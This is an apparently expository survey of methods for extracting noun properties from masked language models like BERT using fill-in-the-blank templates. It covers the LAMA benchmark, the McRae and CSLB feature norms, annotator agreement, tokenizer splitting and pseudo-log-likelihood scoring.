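# Extracting the semantic properties of nouns from language models with fill-in-the-blank prompts

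## Masked language models, fill-in-the-blank prompts and noun properties

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best known, and RoBERTa is a later relative. Because these models are trained to fill in blanks, a researcher can test what one has learned about strawberries by giving it the sentence "most strawberries are [MASK]" and checking which words receive the highest probability. [MASK] stands for the gap, and the sentence is called a cloze prompt. Replacing "strawberries" with a slot turns the prompt into a template, "most NOUNS are [MASK]", which works for any noun with a plural.

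The method works well for some kinds of knowledge, such as which city is the capital of a country, but less well for the ordinary attributes of things. In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) describe the redness of strawberries and the smallness of ants as harder to extract than other types of knowledge. The difficulty comes partly from what people choose to write down and partly from how the model fills in the blank.

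### How the model fills the gap

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In each stretch of text, they chose 15% of the positions at random as prediction targets, masked 80% of these, put a random word in 10%, and left the other 10% unchanged. Their example happens to resemble a property query. When the target is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In every case, training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of "hairy" at that position.

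The mixture guards against a mismatch between training and later use, because the mask symbol never appears when people adapt the model to other tasks, such as classifying reviews. A cloze probe avoids this mismatch because it uses the symbol as training did, but it differs from training in length. Devlin and colleagues trained on spans of text that were typically much longer than a sentence, whereas "a balloon is [MASK]" has only three words besides the mask.

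Inside the network each position starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the word and its place in the sequence. Every layer then updates each vector with information from all the other positions, to the left and to the right. The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, the vector at the gap, $h$, holds whatever the network has computed about the missing word. An output layer compares $h$ with a learned weight vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary entry $w$, adds a learned constant $b_w$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

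$$P(w \mid \text{a balloon is [MASK]}) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h + b_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(u_v \cdot h + b_v)}$$

Here $V$ is the whole vocabulary. If "red" scores one point higher than "round", it gets about 2.7 times the probability. Every entry in $V$ gets some probability, so the output is a complete ranking. The probabilities add up to 1, so "red" can only become more probable if other words become less probable. This is awkward when a question has several right answers rather than one, because they have to share the probability.

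Some entries in $V$ are only parts of words. BERT's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. Devlin and colleagues show "flightless" split into "flight" and "less", and Yang and colleagues show "colorful" split into "color" and "ful". Because each gap holds one piece, the model cannot complete "balloons are [MASK]" with "colorful", whatever it has learned about balloons. A test that expects "colorful" will therefore record a failure caused by the tokenizer.

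Left-to-right models, such as those of the GPT family, use the same kind of output layer but a different vector. They predict each word from the words before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those predictions:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

To query a left-to-right model about balloons, a researcher gives it "a balloon is" and reads its prediction for the next word. Because the gap comes last, the only context the model lacks is the full stop. A masked model can process the full stop, which indicates that one word must finish the sentence, while a left-to-right model may well continue with "a", as the start of a longer phrase. If the template starts with the gap, as in "[MASK] balloons are large", a left-to-right model has no preceding words on which to base its prediction.

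Left-to-right models now do most text generation, but masked models, also called encoders, are still heavily used for tasks that don't require it. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) list semantic search, classification and toxic prompt detection among these tasks, and note that many of the systems still ran on the original BERT. Their replacement, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion tokens with 30% of them hidden. *NeoMME* (2026) groups EuroBERT and mmBERT with it as updated models. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares masked and left-to-right models from matched training runs. The masked models were better at classification and retrieval, while the left-to-right models were better at generation, and further training on the opposite task did not close the gap.

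*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists uses for masked language models that include finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, filtering training data for larger models, and scoring answers in reinforcement learning. The paper's model has two output layers, one for text with 5% of the tokens hidden and one for text with 50% hidden, so anyone probing it has to choose which layer to read.

Masked language models are small enough to study with little computing power, and they give a probability for any word in any gap without further training. What they encode about nouns also matters for their main use, search. A search engine that treats "small blueberry" as a special kind of blueberry will miss pages about blueberries in general.

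### From a readability test to LAMA

Fill-in-the-blank tests are much older than masked language models. In 1953, Wilson Taylor introduced the "cloze procedure" to measure how readable a text is. The tester deletes words, asks people to restore them, and counts the text as easy if they succeed. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Matuschak's *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”* reproduces a passage in which Taylor distinguishes the procedure from the sentence-completion test, where an examiner chooses which words to delete in order to check particular points of knowledge, whereas the cloze procedure deletes words at random.

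By that standard, BERT's training is a cloze test, but "most strawberries are [MASK]" is a sentence-completion test, even if it is called a cloze test. The difference matters for interpreting the results because whoever writes the sentence also decides what counts as knowing the answer. Taylor soon widened the method's scope, though, reporting in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (1956) that cloze scores also track differences between people in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge.

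Psycholinguists used the cloze test to measure how predictable a word is. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it to complete a given sentence. *Filling the gap* (Frade, Santi and Raposo, 2023) reports cloze probabilities for 807 Portuguese sentences. In its first experiment, with 268 sentences and one answer per person, the most popular completion took 60% of the answers on average, but this ranged from 13% to 100% across sentences. Cloze probability also correlates with the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which is weaker for words that the reader expects.

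Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, applied this material to BERT. One of the tests used 34 two-sentence items from a study of the N400. A typical item describes a man who cannot get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and leaves a blank for what he wanted her to stop wearing. Expected words, such as "lipstick" here, had an average cloze probability of 0.74 among people. BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 35.3% of the items and among its first five words in 52.9%. Ettinger compares the human and BERT figures only loosely, since a share of respondents is not a probability over a vocabulary. The test is also small enough that a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) notes that psycholinguistic test sets are carefully constructed but warns that their small size makes statistical conclusions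 difficult.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, worked at a much larger scale. They tested whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base, a database of facts stored as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the last element of the triple in a sentence expressing the fact. Their test, LAMA ("language model analysis"), became one of the most widely used of its kind, according to the 2021 review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*.

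The facts came from four sources. Google-RE supplied birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia. T-REx supplied 41 relations from the Wikidata database, with up to 1,000 facts each. For both, the researchers wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and masked the object. ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense knowledge, supplied 16 relations. For these, they looked for existing sentences that contained both the subject and the object, and masked the object. They also took 305 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and rewrote them as statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by" followed by a gap.

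Petroni and colleagues included only facts with a single-token answer, arguing that producing longer answers would add more settings and obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They also restricted every model to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared, because a larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the right answer first. The main score, precision at 1, is the percentage of facts for which the model ranks the right answer first, averaged over relations. When a subject had several valid answers, they removed the other valid ones from the ranking before checking the one being tested.

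The table gives the results for BERT-large. "Most common answer" is the best score a system can get by always giving the same answers for a relation. The specialised system is a relation extractor, a program that pulls triples out of text, except on SQuAD, where it is the question-answering system DrQA. The extractor was given a lot of help, in the form of sentences known to state the facts and perfect matching of names.

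| Source | Facts | Most common answer | Specialised system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

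In 2019 it was surprising that a model with no training for the task could match a relation extractor. For studying nouns, the T-REx results by relation type are more useful. BERT-large excelled at one-to-one relations such as "capital of". On many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several right answers and an answer can fit several subjects, it beat always guessing the most common answer by little more than two points. Noun properties are many-to-many because a strawberry is both red and sweet, and plenty of other things are red.

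Petroni and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on the models' knowledge, because a different wording of the prompt sometimes worked better, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. They also acknowledge that correct answers can be misleading, since BERT may have learned which names and places tend to occur together without understanding the sentences.

### What a noun property is

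A noun property is an attribute of the things a noun names. The studies covered here mostly look at properties that a single adjective can express, but not every adjective used with a noun expresses one. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, start from the contrast between "red car" and "red strawberry". "Red" in "red car" picks out some cars, whereas in "red strawberry" it excludes almost nothing and draws attention to a property strawberries have anyway.

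In terms of sets, let $N$ be the things the noun names and $A$ the things the adjective is true of. The adjective narrows the noun when $A \cap N$ is smaller than $N$. When $A \cap N = N$, the phrase and the bare noun name the same things. Inference gives a practical test. "She bought a red car" implies "she bought a car", and the reverse fails. With a lobster, Apidianaki and Garí Soler argue, the inference runs both ways, because lobsters are red. (Cooked ones are. Living lobsters are mostly dark, so even a stock example depends on where people usually meet the thing.)

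A prototypical property of a noun is one that holds of all or most of the things the noun names. The definition allows exceptions because requiring a property to hold of every instance would rule out almost every property. Even strawberries are green before they ripen. Whether a property is prototypical depends on both the noun and the adjective, and people sometimes disagree. When three annotators were asked how many apples are red, in the data that Apidianaki and Garí Soler used, one chose "most" and two chose "some". Apidianaki and Garí Soler therefore grouped "red" with the properties that hold of only some apples. To make a prompt, a template turns a phrase such as "red strawberry" into the statement "strawberries are red" and masks the adjective.

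A query for such a property looks like one of LAMA's factual queries. LAMA contains some property queries, taken from ConceptNet's HasProperty relation, though a few of these are plainly faulty. One item is "Time is ___", with "finite" as the expected answer. BERT-large's five most probable words were "short", "passing", "precious", "irrelevant" and "gone". The expected word is missing, but "short" and "precious" are also good descriptions of time.

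Probabilities are harder to interpret for a noun's properties than for a fact with one correct answer. The percentages here are converted from the logarithms that Petroni and colleagues print. For "Adolphe Adam died in", BERT-large gave the correct answer, Paris, about 61% and London 3%. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome and Florence about 17% each. A person has one birthplace, so the even split means that the model has not determined it. For the noun "time", it gave "short" about 18% and "passing" 17%. That split could also mean that the model has not determined the answer, or it could mean that both words fit. If six adjectives fit a noun equally well, even a perfect model could give each at most a sixth of the probability.

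A noun usually has several correct answers. Apidianaki and Garí Soler took their reference answers from feature norms, which are lists of the properties that people wrote down when asked to describe a concept. The 509 nouns they used have 3.1 adjectives each on average, and 98 of the nouns have only one. Yang and colleagues also used a second collection, with 6.6 properties per noun. Neither collection can be complete, so a model may give a true answer that nobody wrote down. LAMA's rule of removing the other valid answers doesn't solve this problem, because it works only for answers that the source lists.

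The other difference is in the training text. Each Google-RE fact comes with a supporting piece of Wikipedia text, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Apidianaki and Garí Soler point out that encyclopaedias also state facts like "a banana is a fruit", while "bananas are yellow" rarely appears anywhere. Writers tend to leave out what their readers can already see, which is known as reporting bias. Yang and colleagues similarly note that people have more reason to write that strawberries are delicious than that they are red.

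## Choosing the reference answers

A property test needs a list of correct answers for each noun, and the score depends heavily on where that list comes from. LAMA already has one, in the questions drawn from ConceptNet's HasProperty relation. When Apidianaki and Garí Soler inspected the 3,894 HasProperty pairs in ConceptNet, they found some that make no sense, such as "informal both", "divine forgive" and "ten 10". LAMA takes its sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday statements that volunteers typed in, and many are long and full of irrelevant detail. In the item about the colour of bananas, "Banana is [MASK]" comes after a statement that a monkey ate some and another that one must know something to understand this event. If a model misses "yellow" there, the irrelevant text may be the cause.

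Apidianaki and Garí Soler used feature norms instead, and Yang and colleagues followed them.

### Feature norms

Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) collected the feature norms in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* from 123 native speakers of British English, who worked online in sessions of 30 nouns. For each noun, such as "zebra", participants completed at least five phrases, each time choosing a linking word from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or a blank for anything else). Thirty people described each noun, and the first release covers 638 nouns.

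Software then tidied the raw answers by removing words like "very" and splitting compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". The researchers merged different wordings of the same idea by hand. They treated two wordings as synonyms if hardly anyone had given both, since someone who has written "made of cloth" has little reason to add "made of fabric".

The last step is to drop features that too few people mentioned. The McRae norms, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, keep a feature only if at least five of the 30 people gave it. The CSLB norms keep any feature that at least two people gave, and researchers can set a stricter limit. In the CSLB answers for "turtle", before the merging by hand, eight people wrote that it is green and seven that it is slow. "Old", "shy" and "graceful" had two each. Only one person wrote "cold-blooded", which is true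 of every turtle, so both limits would exclude it. Four people wrote "is endangered" and two others worded the same idea differently, so that property passes a limit of five only if someone merges the wordings.

The McRae norms cover 541 nouns and draw on responses from about 725 people. Apidianaki and Garí Soler kept only the features that consist of "is" and a single adjective, which excluded features such as "white inside" for a coconut and "tied together with rope" for a raft. The table compares the resulting set with the adjectives that Yang and colleagues took from the CSLB norms.

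| | McRae | CSLB |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns in the full norms | 541 | 638 |
| People describing each noun | 30 | 30 |
| People needed to keep a feature | 5 | 2 |
| Nouns with at least one adjective | 509 | 601 |
| Different adjectives | 209 | 400 |
| Noun-adjective pairs | 1,592 | 3,983 |
| Adjectives per noun | 3.1 | 6.6 |

The CSLB lists are twice as long, probably in large part because of the lower limit. When Devereux and colleagues applied a limit of five to both collections and compared the 415 nouns they share, CSLB averaged 14.4 features per noun and McRae 12.2, not counting categories such as "is a bird". The number of features per noun correlated at only 0.35 across the collections. A noun with a long list in one collection may well have a short one in the other, and a short list makes a noun look harder for the model.

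Both sets have quirks that affect a test of adjectives. In the McRae set, "small" is a correct answer for 120 of the 509 nouns, so a program that always answers "small" would get 24% right. In the CSLB norms, the merging sometimes hides adjectives. "Is lethal" was merged into "does kill" and "is marine" into "lives in the sea", so keeping only the "is" features loses both adjectives. The CSLB release records the original wordings behind each feature, so the lost adjectives can be restored.

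### Labels for how widely a property holds

The McRae norms list "loud", "white", "fast", "red", "large" and "orange" as features of "ambulance", but they don't record how many ambulances are white. Herbelot and Vecchi (2015), in *From concepts to models*, added this information by asking three computer science students to label every noun-feature pair in the norms with "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all". The students had to use "all" if they knew of no exceptions, even if they could imagine some. They had to use "most" if they knew of exceptions, as with ravens being black, since a few are albinos. When in doubt, they had to choose the weaker label.

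The labels are useful but noisy. One student chose "all" for over 70% of the pairs. Herbelot and Vecchi measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes a disagreement between "no" and "all" more than one between "most" and "all". Kappa was 0.45 over the whole set and 0.59 over the 6,120 pairs on which at least two students agreed. Both figures use penalties chosen to maximize agreement. With penalties based on an earlier study, the figures fall to 0.40 and 0.52.

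Agreement also varied with the kind of feature. It was 0.57 for categories ("an axe is a tool") and 0.49 for visible form, but 0.34 for colour, 0.29 for taste and 0.19 for sound. People therefore disagree about many of the adjectives used in a property test. For example, the three students chose "some", "most" and "all" for white bathtubs.

The number of people who mention a feature is a poor substitute for the labels, because Herbelot and Vecchi found that its correlation with how widely the feature holds was below 0.3. Many people may write that bananas are yellow and still disagree about whether to count unripe ones, while few people mention that anchors are inanimate, though all anchors are.

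Apidianaki and Garí Soler counted a noun-property pair as prototypical if it had at least two "all" labels or a combination of "all" and "most", which gave 788 pairs. Another 808 pairs, with labels such as "some" and "few", formed the comparison group. For example, "transparent jar" is in the prototypical group and "breakable jar" is in the comparison group.

### Why a "wrong" answer may be right

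People asked to describe a thing write down what comes to mind and what sets it apart, and they leave out many true statements. In the CSLB norms, "can breathe" is listed for only 6 of 152 animals, according to *COMPS* (2022), which introduces a test of property knowledge built from sentence pairs. Earlier studies commonly treated every unlisted property as false. Under that rule, a model that says all 152 animals can breathe would be marked wrong on 146 of them. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, found a similar gap in the McRae norms, which list teeth for tigers but not for cats.

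People know far more properties of a thing than they list. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* that most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When asked directly, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too.

The same gaps affect how BERT's answers are scored. For mittens, the McRae adjectives are "knitted" and "colourful". Given "mittens are generally [MASK]", BERT produced colours such as "white" and "red", along with "thick", "thin" and "short". All of these can describe mittens, but none counts as correct. For butterflies, it gave five colours where the norms have "colourful". Still, a list that includes both "thick" and "thin" would fit many objects, so these answers are weak evidence that BERT knows much about mittens.

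Apidianaki and Garí Soler measured the size of the problem by having two postgraduate linguists mark BERT-large's answers to the template "most NOUNS are [MASK]" for 90 nouns. For each noun, the linguists decided whether each of the ten most probable words described one of its properties, regardless of whether any resource listed it.

| BERT-large's answers | Annotator A accepted | Annotator B accepted | Both accepted | In the McRae norms | Most the norms could match |
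|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (90 words) | 57 | 45 | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| First five (450 words) | 228 | 166 | 130 | 50 | 327 |
| First ten (900 words) | 426 | 291 | 224 | 89 | 355 |

Even if only the answers that both linguists accepted count, a quarter of the 900 were right, whereas only a tenth matched the norms. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since the 90 nouns have only 355 reference answers in total, so at most 355 of the 900 answers could match. But the gap is just as wide for the first answer, where every noun has at least one reference answer to match. Both linguists accepted 39 of the 90 first answers, and 15 matched the norms.

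The linguists also disagreed with each other about 269 of the 900 words. Cohen's kappa corrects their rate of agreement for what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both linguists accepted 224 words and both rejected 407, so $p_o$ is 631/900, or 0.70. One accepted 426 words in total and the other 291. Two people accepting that many at random would agree on 51% of the 900 words, so $p_e$ is 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.39, which researchers conventionally call "fair". Much of the difficulty is in telling a property from a passing state. BERT-large's answers for "all balloons are [MASK]" included "inflated", "filled", "closed" and "destroyed", and it is not obvious which of these a careful judge should accept.

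Marking by hand is probably too generous, whereas the norms tend to be too strict. The linguists noticed that BERT kept proposing "nocturnal", "solitary" and "shy" for different animals. A judge will often accept "shy" for a wild animal, whether or not the model has learned anything about that animal. One way to check for this is to mix in words that the model proposed for other nouns and count how many the judges accept.

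An easier remedy is to add synonyms automatically. The norms describe a bomb as "lethal", so "deadly" counts as wrong if the test requires an exact match. Apidianaki and Garí Soler ran a second evaluation that also accepted each reference adjective's synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Accuracy went up, as they expected. Synonyms don't help with the butterfly, though, because "white" and "brown" aren't synonyms of "colourful", and they can't add a property that nobody listed. They can also let in wrong answers when an adjective has several meanings. For example, the synonyms of "light" in "light blue" don't describe a feather's weight.

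### Asking people to fill the gap

Writing a description is a different task from completing a sentence. Apidianaki and Garí Soler expect that people would give different properties if they saw the same fill-in-the-blank sentences as the model, and planned to collect such answers. This would make the comparison more direct, because both people and the model would be completing sentences like "most strawberries are".

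Research on reading shows how many people this would take. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, asked why GPT-2's probabilities predict reading times better than human cloze responses do. Their human data had about 40 to 90 responses per gap, and often nobody had given the word that actually came next. Its estimated probability was then zero, so they adjusted the estimates:

$$P(w) = \frac{C_w + 1}{N + V}$$

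$C_w$ is the number of people who gave the word $w$, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $V$ is a constant set to 200. With 40 responses, a word that nobody gave gets 1/240, or about 0.4%, and a word that all 40 people gave gets 41/240, or only about 17%. The formula removes the zeros without adding any information about the rare words. Nair and Oh conclude that the coarseness of the human data is one of three reasons they predict reading times less well, and call for cloze studies with finer resolution.

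The coarseness is worse for a list of properties, because each person supplies only one word. Suppose 2% of people would complete "most strawberries are" with "juicy". The chance that nobody gives that answer is $0.98^{40}$, or 45%, with 40 respondents, and still 13% with 100. Each template would also need its own responses. Apidianaki and Garí Soler used 11 templates, so collecting 100 responses for each of their 509 nouns in every suitable template would take more than half a million answers.

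Human responses are the right reference for a study of how people complete sentences, but they are a poor substitute for a list of true properties. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used a larger collection of human responses, with at least 100 for each of 3,085 sentence beginnings. They compared these with the predictions of Pythia, a family of left-to-right models in several sizes. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, but even the best match gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people had chosen. A model that predicts human responses poorly may still rank true properties highly. For example, if most people answer "red" for strawberries, a model that ranks "sweet" higher differs from them, but both properties are true.

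### Letting a language model complete the list

Checking every noun against every property can also fill the gaps in feature norms, but there are many pairs to check. Misra and colleagues extended the CSLB norms by hand for 521 nouns and 3,645 properties, and *COMPS* uses the result. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual version of *COMPS*, still relies on those lists. It uses language models only to translate them, and human experts correct the translations.

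Other researchers have used language models to do the checking. Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of 278 properties from the McRae norms was a common trait of each of 1,854 things. The number of things labelled dangerous rose from 121 to 299, and the number labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335, though some of the increase may reflect the larger set of nouns. For the ten properties they checked, GPT-4o had kept 94–100% of the noun–property pairs that people had listed. This suggests that GPT-4o misses few true pairs, but the check didn't measure how many of the new pairs are false.

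Suresh and colleagues tested for false additions too. They collected features from people for 786 nouns, then had other people judge 10,545 noun-feature pairs as true or false. The judges disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. The researchers compared language models on the 6,122 pairs where the judges were unanimous, and chose a two-step procedure in which Flan-T5 proposes additions and GPT-4o confirms them. The average number of features per noun grew from about 20 to about 700.

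The procedure separated true from false pairs well, with a $d'$ above 3. ($d'$ measures discrimination and is 0 for guessing; accepting 93% of true pairs and 7% of false ones gives about 3.) But the test left out the hard pairs, those on which people disagreed. Small error rates also matter because there are about 8,200 features to check. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the false pairs, each noun would gain about 75 false properties. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth may come from such errors.

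They also asked 31 students which of two things was more like a third, using 1,424 triplets for which the original and extended lists predicted opposite answers. The majority's answer matched the extended lists 86% of the time. For instance, the extended lists put an accordion closer to a flute than to a geyser, while the original ones did the reverse. So the additions do contain real information about the nouns. But a similarity judgement averages over hundreds of features and can be right even if many of them are wrong, while a property test scores each adjective separately.

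Using a language model to produce the reference answers also risks circularity, because the model being tested is a language model too. GPT-4o and BERT both learned from text by people who leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual. If that leads both models to the same error about a noun, scoring BERT against GPT-4o's answers will count the error as correct. A model similar to the one that produced the answers will also tend to score higher than one that isn't, for reasons unrelated to the nouns. Suresh and colleagues reduce the risk somewhat by taking all the features from people and using models only to decide which other nouns share them. Even so, Flan-T5 should never be tested against answers it helped produce.

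### Choosing and cleaning a set

For English nouns, the McRae adjectives are a sensible starting point because they allow a direct comparison with published BERT results. The CSLB adjectives are better for a new study because they are more complete, and the counts let a researcher check whether the conclusions hold under a stricter limit. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* lists norms for other languages, including Dutch, Italian, Chinese and Finnish, as well as norms from children and from blind people. A study of colour alone can use one of the smaller colour datasets.

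Whichever set is used, its adjectives need checking against the model's tokenizer. Yang and colleagues count 106 entries in the McRae set whose adjective BERT splits into pieces, so BERT cannot produce them in a single gap. An open-vocabulary test should drop these entries or report them separately. British and American spellings should both count. In the CSLB norms, it is worth searching the original wordings for adjectives that the merging hid. For questions about prototypical properties, the safest pairs are those that all three of Herbelot and Vecchi's students labelled "all" or "most".

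Researchers should set aside some nouns for choosing the template, as Yang and colleagues did with 50 from CSLB, and compute the final score on the rest. For a sample of the remaining nouns, people should mark the answers by hand. The fairest way is to pool the top answers from every model in the comparison with the adjectives from the norms and some decoys from other nouns, then shuffle them so that the judges can't tell where a word came from. Three judges are better than two, because a majority can settle disagreements. The judges need a written rule for states such as "inflated", and the study should report their kappa next to the scores. A language model can suggest missing properties for the judges to consider, provided that people make the final decision and the model isn't one of those being tested.

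## Scoring the model's answers

To run a probe, a researcher puts the noun in the template, gives the sentence to the model, ranks the words that could fill the gap, and looks for the reference answers in the ranking. Each step involves choices that can change the score by many points.

### From template to ranked list

To fill their templates, Apidianaki and Garí Soler generated plurals with a program and corrected its mistakes by hand. They put nouns that the McRae norms list in the plural, such as "scissors", only into plural templates, and mass nouns, such as "rice", only into singular ones.

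Open-vocabulary scoring ranks every entry in the model's vocabulary, so any word can rank first. In Apidianaki and Garí Soler's experiments, most of BERT-large's top answers were adjectives, but prompts like "a balloon can be [MASK]" produced past participles, each of which moves the adjectives below it down one rank.

Candidate ranking avoids this by ranking only a fixed list. Yang and colleagues used all the adjectives in the norms as candidates, 209 for McRae and 400 for CSLB, so "red" for a strawberry competes with adjectives that people gave for other nouns. If every candidate is a single vocabulary entry, the candidates keep the order they had in the full ranking, so a reference answer can move up but not down. Candidate ranking is therefore easier than the open-vocabulary test, and its scores are higher. With the template "most NOUNS are [MASK]", BERT-large had a reference answer among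 its first ten words for 56% of the McRae nouns in the open-vocabulary test, and among its first five for 60% in candidate ranking.

Open-vocabulary scoring shows which words the model ranks highest in its whole vocabulary, while candidate ranking shows whether it ranks a strawberry's properties above those of other things. Candidate ranking is closer to what most researchers want to know, but it doesn't fix the gaps in the norms. "White" is on the candidate list because people gave it for other nouns, but it still counts as wrong for mittens because the norms don't list it there. Scores also depend on the length of the list, since a random ranking puts any given answer in the first ten 4.8% of the time with 209 candidates and 2.5% with 400.

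Candidate ranking also requires a probability for every candidate. Yang and colleagues didn't have enough control over GPT-3 to get these, so they showed it a sample answer for "kiwi" and asked it to write ten adjectives for each noun. GPT-3 was therefore tested with an open vocabulary, while the other models were tested on a fixed list.

### Answers of several word pieces

A split adjective such as "colorful" ("color" plus "ful") needs two gaps and has two probabilities. Yang and colleagues combine them by averaging. For an adjective $a$ with pieces $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the score is

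$$\text{Score}(a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(w_i \mid \text{all other pieces in the sentence})$$

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and values closer to zero are better. A plain sum would usually give longer adjectives lower scores because it adds up more negative numbers, and taking the average removes that penalty.

BERT-large failed almost completely on split adjectives. In the 106 McRae pairs with such adjectives, none of the adjectives ranked in the top ten, whereas a random ranking would have put about five there. In the CSLB set, which has 429 such pairs, recall at 10 was 0.6%, also below chance.

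These results are odd, because the formula should favour split adjectives. "ful" is easy to predict when "color" is visible, and vice versa, so both probabilities should be high. Most likely, the program hid all the pieces at once, which makes each of them hard to guess. Whatever the cause, BERT-large's near-zero scores on these adjectives are a poor measure of its knowledge of the nouns. Anyone reusing the method should check the scores of a few split words by hand.

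The counts of split adjectives also need checking. Yang and colleagues report 590 pairs with a split adjective for RoBERTa and only 12 for GPT-2, although both models cut text into pieces in the same way. A missing space before the adjective probably explains the difference. The tokenizers treat "red" at the start of a text and "red" after a space as different strings, and they split words more often when no space comes before them. It is safer to tokenize the whole sentence with the adjective in place.

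Split nouns are a much smaller problem. Apidianaki and Garí Soler compared nouns for which BERT-large's top ten words included a correct answer with nouns for which they didn't. In four of the 11 templates, split nouns were significantly more common among the failures, but the differences were small. With "a NOUN is usually [MASK]", for example, split nouns made up 30.7% of the failures and 28.2% of all nouns. Splitting may not be the cause, since BERT splits rare words and also saw fewer sentences containing them in training.

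### Scoring the whole sentence

Another approach is to put each candidate in the gap and score the finished sentence. The score for "Most strawberries are red" can then be compared with the score for "Most strawberries are colorful", and adjectives can be included regardless of how many pieces the model splits them into. A left-to-right model gives the sentence a probability directly, but a masked model doesn't.

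Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The program makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

$W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden. The pseudo-log-likelihood isn't the logarithm of a true probability, and Salazar and colleagues use the name "San Francisco" to show how much the two can differ. GPT-2 gives the name a log probability of −8.7, mostly because "San" is an unlikely way to start a text. RoBERTa gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.0, because each half of the name makes the other easy to guess. The pseudo-log-likelihood therefore measures how well the words of a sentence fit together more than how often the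 sentence occurs.

Scoring whole sentences takes much more computation than reading the gap, which needs one run of the model per noun, or 509 runs for the McRae set. Whole-sentence scoring needs one run per token, and "Most strawberries are red." has at least five tokens including the full stop, so scoring 209 adjectives for 509 nouns takes more than 530,000 runs. Salazar and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to estimate the score in a single run, but this made it somewhat less accurate at choosing between speech transcripts.

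Split words distort this score too, this time in their favour. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The word may be surprising in its sentence, but each piece is easy to guess from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova's correction hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word:

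$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(W) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(w_t \mid W \text{ without pieces } t, \dots, |w| \text{ of word } w)$$

The model now has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", then "uven" after "so", then "ir" after both.

As an invented example, suppose "red" has a probability of 5% in the gap, for a log-probability of −3.0, and each piece of "colorful" has a probability of 90% when the other is visible. The original method gives "colorful" −0.2, which ranks it far above "red". If "color" has a probability of only 0.1% when "ful" is hidden, the corrected method gives "colorful" −7.0, which ranks it below "red". (These scores leave out the other words in the sentence.) Averaging over the two pieces would give "colorful" −3.5, almost level with "red", because the high probability of "ful" offsets the low probability of "color".

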